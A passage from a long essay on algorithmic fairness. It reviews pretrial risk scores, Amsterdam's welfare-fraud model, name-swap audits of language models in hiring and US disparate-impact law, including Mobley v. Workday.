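Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of more than a million Kentucky cases found that the law raised releases only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Once she allowed for trends that differed by region, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention. This is consistent with Albright's finding, because judges can override recommendations unequally without widening the final gap. In further research on Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient even when the score was the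 same, perhaps because it shielded them from blame if a released defendant reoffended. A county could therefore change who goes to jail by changing the recommendation attached to each score, even if the predictions stayed the same.

Overriding a tool can be justified. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia often departed from a sentencing tool to show leniency to young defendants, whom it rated as high risk. Many people think youth is a reason for mercy. But Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated in 2023 that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, in both accuracy and fairness. So letting a person override a tool may make its use fairer or less fair, depending on the person.

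### Showing people that a model is biased

Showing officials on screen how biased a model is might lead them to decide more fairly. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans who had no special expertise: 12 Black men, 12 Black women, 12 white men and 12 white women. Each participant granted or denied parole to people whose profiles came from altered COMPAS data. The researchers copied each criminal history across races and sexes, so that reoffending was equally common in every group, and added photographs of faces.

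Participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation labeled as coming from an AI, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The order of the three conditions varied. There was no AI. The recommendations were balanced so that they gave no useful information, and the charts were generated from random numbers.

The team measured the gap between each participant's results for Black and white candidates, or for men and women, ignoring its direction. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

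| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Share denied parole, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| False positive rate, by race | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| False positive rate, by sex | 29.2 | 22.9 | 12.9 |
| False negative rate, by race | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts significantly reduced bias compared with people deciding alone. Accuracy stayed at about 60 percent throughout.

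The number of decisions could explain the whole effect. Someone who decides 8 cases sees only 4 candidates of each race, so one unlucky guess changes their accuracy for that race by 25 percentage points. An unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time would, by chance alone, show an average racial gap in accuracy of about 27 points after 8 decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32. The reported gaps are no larger than these. For false positive rates, each participant deciding alone saw only two candidates of each race who would not reoffend, so chance would produce a gap of about 37 points.

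The team ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers did not matter, but this arithmetic suggests that they did. The team also reports that positive predictive value, the share of parole denials that were right, rose from 45 percent to 63 percent. But if half the candidates reoffend and 60 percent of all decisions are right, more than half of all denials must be right. The 45 percent figure is probably an average of individual ratios, each based on a few denials.

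The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such charts make people fairer. Giving everyone the same number of cases in each condition would have removed the problem. Participants rated the version with charts 65 out of 100 for ease of use, compared with 76 for deciding alone. They agreed with the recommendations about as often with a chart as without one. When asked about the charts, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent.

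### Compared with people deciding alone

When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that this was also a decision, although it didn't look like one. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always maintained that the old process discriminated, but she didn't see that as a reason to add an algorithm.

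The strongest evidence for scores comes from simulations. Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors estimated in 2018 that New York City could jail about 42 percent fewer defendants before trial, with no increase in missed court dates, if it released people in order of predicted risk. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Judges released many people the algorithm rated very risky and jailed others it rated much safer. But the estimate depends on judges following the ranking, and judges in Kentucky mostly returned to their old habits.

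By contrast, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and their colleagues found in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that showing a judge a risk assessment in randomly selected cases did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. They also found that following the tool without the judge would have produced worse decisions. Although the trial covers one tool in one county, it is better evidence than the New York study of what happens when a court adopts a score. The New York study is more useful for estimating how much judges' decisions could improve.

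Developers sometimes check only how often a tool agrees with past human decisions. Suppose caseworkers screen 1,000 women and 1,000 men and wrongly flag 60 of the women and 40 of the men. A model that copied them exactly would have 100 percent agreement and repeat all their mistakes. A model that cleared 20 of the 60 women would wrongly flag equal numbers of women and men, but its agreement would fall to 99 percent. Agreement would also be 99 percent if the model instead wrongly flagged another 20 women, so the rate doesn't show whether a model has reduced the disparity or widened it. It is especially uninformative if officials saw the tool's score before they decided, since they may have agreed with it only because they saw it.

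### A trial that could settle the question

To learn whether Smart Check made the process fairer, Amsterdam would have had to run both processes at once. It could have randomly assigned each application to caseworkers alone or to caseworkers using the model, with the same number of investigations in each group. The two groups of applicants would then differ only by chance, so a change in who applies could not explain a difference in results. Separate staff for each group would keep caseworkers from learning which applications the model tends to flag and applying the same patterns to the other group.

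The city would also need a trustworthy count of mistakes. It could have investigators examine a random sample of all applications, flagged or not, without knowing which arm they came from or whether anyone had flagged them. The random sample would reveal the errors that each process missed, and the blinding would keep a flag from influencing the verdict. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a later letter to the city council, proposes something similar for the city's human checks, adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion to see whether bias plays a part.

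Before the trial, the city would have to choose a fairness criterion, the groups to compare and the largest gap it would accept. The size of the trial depends on that gap. Suppose both processes wrongly flag about 10 percent of applicants, but one treats women and men equally and the other wrongly flags women 22 percent more often than men. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need about 29,000 applications, or roughly five years at the pilot's pace. If one process wrongly flagged women twice as often as men, about 2,500 applications would be enough. A single city can therefore rule out a large gap fairly quickly, but would have to pool its results with other cities to detect smaller ones. It would also have to keep measuring, because the effect in Kentucky faded over time.

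Such a trial would compare two ways of choosing whom to investigate, so it would not resolve the Participation Council's doubt that the investigations were worth the burden on the people investigated. A third arm with far fewer investigations would help, if the city recorded how much money it lost and how many applicants avoided delays and debts. De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

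## Whether the criteria can be applied to language models

Fairness criteria assume a single task, a known population and a recorded outcome. Amsterdam's Smart Check fit these assumptions because it had one task in one city, and investigators' files showed which past applications had merited investigation. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes free text and can serve thousands of tasks. A hospital might use it to screen nurses and a law firm to draft letters. Often nobody records what the right answer would have been, and the developer may replace the model within months.

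### The argument that no general-purpose model can be fair

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose model cannot feasibly meet even one demanding fairness criterion across all its uses. The first of several criteria they consider is unawareness, which requires that a model not use traits such as sex. A designer can delete the column for sex from a table, but text reveals such traits throughout. If a story says Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, replacing "Portugal" with "a country" removes the explanation. Models can also guess people's age, location and gender from what they write on Reddit.

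Comparing groups by error rates or calibration requires a population of people, which a collection of web pages does not provide. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair in every population. As with Hedden's coins, a group's error rates depend on how many clear cases it contains, so a model can have equal error rates across groups in one city and unequal ones in another.

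Different tasks also need different information. A lender may have to ignore sex, while a doctor often needs to know it, so removing information about sex from a model they both use would harm the doctor's patients. For each task, individual fairness would need a measure of similarity, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model.

Finally, combining fair models can give an unfair result. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen résumés and another to screen cover letters, and each passes half the men and half the women. If both models pass the same men, but their decisions about women are independent of each other, then half the men pass both screens and only a quarter of the women do.

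Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically. Their argument is convincing against a developer who advertises a model as fair in general, but much less convincing against a hospital that uses one version of a model, with fixed instructions, to screen applicants for nursing jobs. The hospital has a single task and a definable pool of applicants, and it can find out who does the job well. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in specific contexts. The hospital would have to test the instructions along with the model, and repeat the test whenever either changed.

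### Identical résumés with different names

Most researchers have no outcomes for real applicants, so they borrow a method from labor economics. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Researchers can audit a language model the same way, by giving it the same résumé under two names and comparing the answers. The audit needs no recorded outcomes because the identical résumés make the applicants equally qualified. It tests less than counterfactual fairness does, because it changes only the name and not the life the résumé describes.

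In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran such an audit on 14 models. They took 6,006 American advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second test compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs. The table shows six of the models, with gaps in percentage points. A positive gap favors white or male names.

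| Model | Released | Called back | Race gap | 95% interval | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | +0.11 |
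| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | −0.67 |

In the race test, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favored white names. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favored Black names, two favored them weakly, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favored women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first reversed the bias and then moved it toward zero. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one model in the study dates from 2023. Their comparison with human employers is also loose. They note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found within large American companies, but the overall gap in that experiment was 2.1 points, almost the same as the model's. GPT-3.5-turbo also advanced nine in ten applicants, which few employers do.

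A model can have an average gap near zero and still make many decisions that change with the name. GPT-oss-120b called back only the white-named applicant in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named one in 1,421. These nearly cancel in the average, but together they make up 12 percent of all pairs, and about 45 percent of the model's callbacks went to someone whose otherwise identical counterpart it rejected. Some of these differences may be random. The same model called back 13 percent of applicants in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, which suggests that more than names affected its answers. An applicant who lost an interview this way can complain of arbitrary treatment even if neither race did worse overall.

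### Why the audits disagree

Earlier audits had reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same model. Nghiem and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women's names when choosing among candidates but gave women lower salaries when assessing them one at a time. Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that the form of the question explains much of the disagreement. Lukk gave 14 models appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models favored minorities when they rated each appeal separately, but placed some minority groups lower when they ranked appeals side by side.

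Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several people. When the appeals differed only in the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When each name came with a different story, so that the test was less obvious, the gap was $121. People's reasons for needing money affected their shares far more than their race or gender did.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this pattern held in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they put 40 names on 12 profiles and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting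 rates for Black-named and white-named applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

The models usually identified an obvious fairness test. When Vohra and Ravikiran later showed them sets of applications that differed only in the applicants' names and asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They also ranked all the applicants in these sets equal. But they did both just as often when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties may simply reflect the otherwise identical content. The models called only 2 percent of the disguised sets fairness tests, and none of the applications they saw singly. The last result is reassuring about Gao and colleagues' findings, since the models in that study also saw one applicant at a time.

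The order in which applicants were listed affected their ranking about as much as their race or gender did. The first applicant listed gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. We cannot tell from the data which effect is really larger. Listing order becomes a group fairness problem if it is related to group membership, as it may be when an employer lists applicants alphabetically by surname.

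The two hiring audits conflict less than they appear to. Nine of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested had racial gaps below one percentage point. Gaps that small take thousands of pairs to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran found weak evidence of a gap in the same direction, with hiring ratings 0.047 points higher for Black names. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies. It favored Black names by 1.04 percentage points in Gao and colleagues' study and rated them slightly higher in Vohra and Ravikiran's, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

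The range of applications probably matters too. A name can change a yes-or-no answer only if the application is near the model's threshold. Gao and colleagues used thousands of combinations of jobs and résumés, so many were probably near it. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 hiring profiles, and if most of these were far from the threshold, names could rarely have changed the answer. Their data are good evidence about those 12 profiles, but weaker evidence about the applications an employer receives.

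### Company details, job advertisements and other cues

Audits with short, generic instructions can also miss bias that appears in a more realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a simple hiring test in which several leading models showed almost no bias. When they added details such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, favoring Black and female candidates. Every version of the instructions warned against discrimination. The models' written reasons sounded neutral, so a recruiter who read them would not have noticed the bias.

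Removing names from résumés did not solve the problem, because the models also favored candidates who listed an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal calculations instead. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents race. For each new résumé, they moved the model's numbers to the midpoint between the averages along that direction, and they did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below one.

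An employer with access to a language model's internals can remove much of the model's information about race for one task and leave the model intact for others. This partly answers the objection that nobody can make a language model unaware of race. But such an edit would be harmful in a task where race or sex matters.

The wording of a job advertisement can also change the gaps. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited candidates whose profiles stated their race. With advertisements that welcomed underrepresented groups, Black candidates averaged 8.45 out of 10 and white candidates 7.16. With phrases such as "seamless cultural fit," the averages were 6.25 and 6.16. The second kind of language therefore removed most of Black candidates' advantage but did not put them below white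 candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe it as penalizing Black candidates, since their ratings fell further.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate salaries. The work history, education and skills stayed the same, but names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive words changed together. For example, the men's versions might say "decisive" where the women's said "empathetic." Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

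The team then tested the effects of the name line and the descriptive words separately on 300 résumés, using four of the models. In the recruiter role, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three models. In the expert role, they had a clear effect in only one model. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role.

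This helps explain an apparent contradiction about GPT-4o-mini, which favored women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' callback test but gave the men's versions $899 more in the recruiter role here. With the descriptions held fixed, its estimates for men were $329 lower, a difference that could be chance, so the men's advantage seems to have come from the descriptions. A recruiter could defend paying more for someone described as a "business leader," but if people tend to describe equally able men and women differently, the model's pay estimates for them will differ too.

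### What the name test leaves out

A model that called back applicants by coin toss would, on average, treat Black and white names equally. An evaluation therefore needs both the name test and a test of whether the model can tell good applicants from bad ones. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built the second kind of test from 186 job descriptions. They generated a résumé that met a job's requirements, then made a weaker version by deleting some required qualifications and a stronger one by adding preferred ones. A valid screener should pick the stronger of two résumés and decline to choose between two that differ only in irrelevant details.

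Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96 percent of the unequal pairs, and many other models did worse. The models also often chose between equally qualified people when they could have declined to choose. Because the résumés are invented so that one candidate in each unequal pair is better, an auditor can compare how often a model prefers a weaker Black candidate to a stronger white one with how often it does the reverse. That comes close to comparing error rates, but only for invented résumés. Real applicants often have different strengths, and a model that does well on the easy pairs may still judge those applicants badly.

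*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used the same approach for 14 jobs in India, with 210 résumés and four models. It found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames. The models did less well on its tests of validity. When MiniMax-M3 judged a résumé for a software job, deleting three required qualifications lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. Two of the models picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when they saw it first. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first applicant had the advantage, so an employer cannot assume that position always has the same effect.

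Scores from different models are also not interchangeable. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's acceptances from its rejections ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the model. An employer that switched models but kept a threshold of 60 could change who gets an interview. These scores are not probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they are calibrated within groups without linking them to outcomes.

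Equal treatment of names does not guarantee equal error rates either. A model might treat both names on a résumé alike but misread the way members of one group usually write. Two studies found biases that a test changing only names would miss. Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Glazko and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed awards related to disability.

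### When groups should be treated differently

All the audits so far count any response to group membership as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) object in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the right answer sometimes depends on the group. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences could get a perfect score on 32 of them.

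One test of language models uses eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer treats groups of people differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only where it should. Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly does so in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 60 percent, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75 percent.

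GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 95 percent on two popular older tests but rarely above 75 percent on these measures. Telling models to avoid bias usually reduced their difference awareness. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was. Telling models to pay more attention to differences led them to draw distinctions where they should not.

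Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models decide whether a question called for different treatment before answering it. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, which suggests that models often have the ability. But correcting a wrong first decision did not always improve the final answer, so the default to equal treatment cannot be the whole problem.

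Zhang and colleagues used only the four sets that depend on values. One of these is about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into certain occupations. Eidelson's concern with patterned inequality is a reason to answer yes, but someone who thinks race must never affect a decision would answer no. A higher score on these sets therefore means closer agreement with the people who wrote the questions. The answers in the factual sets are harder to dispute. If a model gets the law on religious accommodation wrong, an employer who relies on it could unlawfully turn away an applicant.

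### Testing a system in use

An employer that wants to know whether its hiring system is fair should test it with the same model version, instructions and job advertisements that it uses for real applicants. Employers have a practical reason to find out, since a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminate. An auditor could copy real applications, change the name, dialect or mention of a disability, and mix the copies in with incoming applications so that nothing marks them as a test. Sending some applications twice without changes would show how often the system's output varies by chance. If the system compares several people at once, the auditor should also shuffle their order.

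The number of pairs such a test needs depends on how often the change affects a decision and how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. If swapping names changes 10 percent of decisions, the auditor needs about 7,800 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap and about 870 for a three-point gap, both modest numbers for software to process.

The auditor should also plant some bias in the data to check that the test can detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their rankings and reran the same analysis. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not distinguish planted gaps of 0.10 or less from zero, so a gap of that size could still exist when the analysis detects none.

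Mistakes in the comparison can also produce misleading results. When Vohra and Ravikiran tried different wording on a smaller sample, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points. This was because a mistake in assigning names had put more of the Black names on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap almost vanished.

None of this shows whether the system is right about real people. To find out, the employer has to learn something about the applicants it rejects. It could interview a random sample of them and a sample of those the system advanced, using the same structured interview and interviewers who don't know the system's decisions. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply, and the system advances 300 from each group.

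| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced and qualified | 210 | 210 |
| Advanced but not qualified | 90 | 90 |
| Rejected but qualified | 70 | 140 |
| Rejected and not qualified | 630 | 560 |
| Share of qualified people rejected | 25% | 40% |

The system advances equal shares of both groups, and its recommendations are right equally often for both, but it turns away qualified Black people far more often. The employer learns this only from the interviews with rejected applicants. The system could pass every name test if the cause were something like the way people describe their experience. Interviewers can be biased too, so the employer should later compare their ratings with how well the people it hired do the job.

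The test should also include the recruiters who use the system. In an experiment with 528 participants, Wilson and colleagues found that people followed a moderately biased AI's recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. When the developer releases a new model, the employer can rerun the altered applications in a day, but it will take months to learn whether it rejects the right people.

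## Whether the law should judge methods or effects

Suppose the employer's interviews show that its hiring system rejects 40 percent of qualified Black applicants and 25 percent of qualified white ones. Nobody intended the gap, and the system never used race. The employer needs to know whether it has broken the law anyway, and whether it may use race to close the gap.

US law has two relevant doctrines. Disparate treatment means making a decision because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. An employer has to look at its results by race and sex to avoid disparate impact, but if it then adjusts decisions by race or sex, it risks a claim of disparate treatment.

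Algorithms sharpen this conflict, partly because motive is hard to find. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a lawsuit over hiring software in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded in her 2024 order that nobody would be liable unless people could sue the vendor. If the tool had learned the same pattern from old hiring records, even the vendor might have had no motive. But anyone with the records can easily count the effects. Algorithms also sharpen the conflict because many corrections, such as group-specific thresholds or the reweighting that Amsterdam tried, require using the protected characteristic.

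### Neutral rules with unequal results

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to neutral rules. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

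*Wards Cove* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough, and that workers must identify the particular practice that caused it. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the doctrine's usual reading, sets out the three steps of a case:

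1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses an equally effective practice with less impact.

### What the four-fifths rule measures

The usual test for the first step is the four-fifths rule. As Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe it, a selection rate below 80 percent of the majority group's is initial evidence of adverse impact. If an employer advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants, the rates are 30 and 20 percent. The second rate is about 67 percent of the first, so the employer fails the test.

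The rule is a loose version of statistical parity because it compares only selection rates. The table applies it to three tools. The second is the tool from the two-group example, used here to reject everyone it flags, and the third is the hiring system with the interviews.

| | Selection rates | Ratio | Calibration or errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that selects exactly the qualified people | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | No mistakes in either group |
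| Tool in the two-group example | 80% and 40% | 0.50 | Scores calibrated within groups |
| Hiring system with interviews | 30% and 30% | 1.00 | Rejects 25% and 40% of qualified people |

The perfect tool and the calibrated tool both fail, and the only tool that passes is the one that rejects qualified Black applicants more often.

The ratio can also hide large differences in rejection rates when selection rates are high. An employer that selects 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another passes with a ratio of 0.89, although it rejects people in the second group twice as often. In small samples, one person's luck can decide the result. Selecting three out of ten people from one group and two out of ten from another gives a ratio of 0.67, the same as selecting 300 and 200 out of a thousand.

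A failing ratio only begins the case, however. An employer with the perfect tool should win at the second step, because its selections track the ability to do the job. The law therefore treats accuracy as a defense. The third step matters more for algorithms than it did for diplomas, because a developer can search among equally accurate models for one with a smaller gap, whereas Duke Power could not have quickly drawn up many alternative tests.

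### The case for judging effects

Duke Power's history is a good reason to judge effects. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect, yet the trial court found no intent to discriminate. A rule that requires proof of motive can miss even a case like this. It would also miss harms that no one intended, such as those to Black patients from the health score that predicted cost instead of illness. The score's makers had no reason to notice these harms until someone measured them.

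*Griggs* also rests on a modest principle. If a requirement does not help predict who will do the job well, the employer loses little by dropping it, and the people it excluded get a chance. Someone can accept this without thinking that groups are owed equal shares of jobs. The doctrine does not go far enough for people who hold that decisions must not deepen existing injustice, because it lets an employer defend a job-related test even if some applicants do worse on it because they went to bad schools.

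### The argument about quotas

The main objection to judging effects is that employers will avoid lawsuits by hiring to meet statistical targets. Suppose the perfect tool's owner wants to reach a ratio of 0.8 while still advancing 500 people. The owner has to advance 277 from the first group and 223 from the second, which means rejecting 23 qualified people and advancing 23 unqualified ones. The 23 qualified people could fairly say that they were rejected because of their race. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court warned that quotas might be the only practicable option for many employers if statistics alone could establish a case.

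*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how an employer trying to avoid liability for disparate impact can become liable for disparate treatment. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. It threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful disparate treatment, because the department lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for keeping the results.

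The objection is more serious the more it costs to defend a good test. Federal guidelines from 1978 set out how employers can prove that a test is valid, and the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for showing that a test predicts job performance. An employer that finds this too expensive may well prefer to balance its numbers across groups. But the expense is also a reason to make validation cheaper, and a company that builds a predictive model ought to be comparing the model's predictions with people's performance anyway.

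### When a correction becomes discrimination

An employer can use group membership at several points. It can count results by race and change nothing, or compare models by the racial gaps in their results and adopt one that never uses race. It can also use race to reweight the training data, or apply a different threshold to each group. Different thresholds are the clearest case of disparate treatment, and the 1991 Act specifically bans using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

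Choosing between models is harder to classify. Nobody's race affects how the chosen model scores them, and an employer that chooses before anyone applies, unlike New Haven, takes nothing from a known person. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral action to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. This is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact case. By the office's own account, an employer that refuses an equally effective alternative with less racial impact gives grounds to suspect it of discrimination, yet an employer that adopts the alternative because of its racial impact may also be discriminating. The employer could avoid both problems only by adopting the alternative for some other reason.

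### Federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on June 9, 2026, written for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. It concludes that the commission's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone and push employers toward decisions based on race. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. On its reading, a practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and the plaintiff must prove that the practice itself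 caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost.

The opinion departs sharply from *Griggs*. It presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related, but Duke Power lost over those two kinds of requirement. The Court in *Griggs* also said that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation." The office answers that the Supreme Court's thinking has changed. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The opinion is therefore a plausible forecast of what the Court might do to Title VII, but the Court has not done it yet.

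The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. Workers can still sue, but they can expect less federal help and more employers using the office's arguments.

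### State responses

Several states have moved the other way. On September 17, 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance stating that disparate-impact liability remains valid under state and federal law (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, and Colorado replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI in May (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

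Since October, employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that an automated tool was involved. The state's human rights commission may consider whether an employer tested for bias, but testing does not guarantee protection. A national employer could face liability in Illinois for a result that the federal government would not pursue.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

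Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that employers rejected him every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

Workday argued that it only sells software. In July 2024, Lin held that it could be liable as the employers' "agent" if they had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. The case therefore depends on disparate impact, the doctrine that the federal government is trying to narrow.

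In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group, under a standard that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes as a "low bar." The age claim is the largest part of the case and the part the June opinion affects least. The federal age discrimination law is separate from Title VII, and the Office of Legal Counsel explicitly left it aside because the Constitution does not treat age like race.

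On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled on Workday's latest motion to dismiss. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, summarize the order:

- California's discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters.
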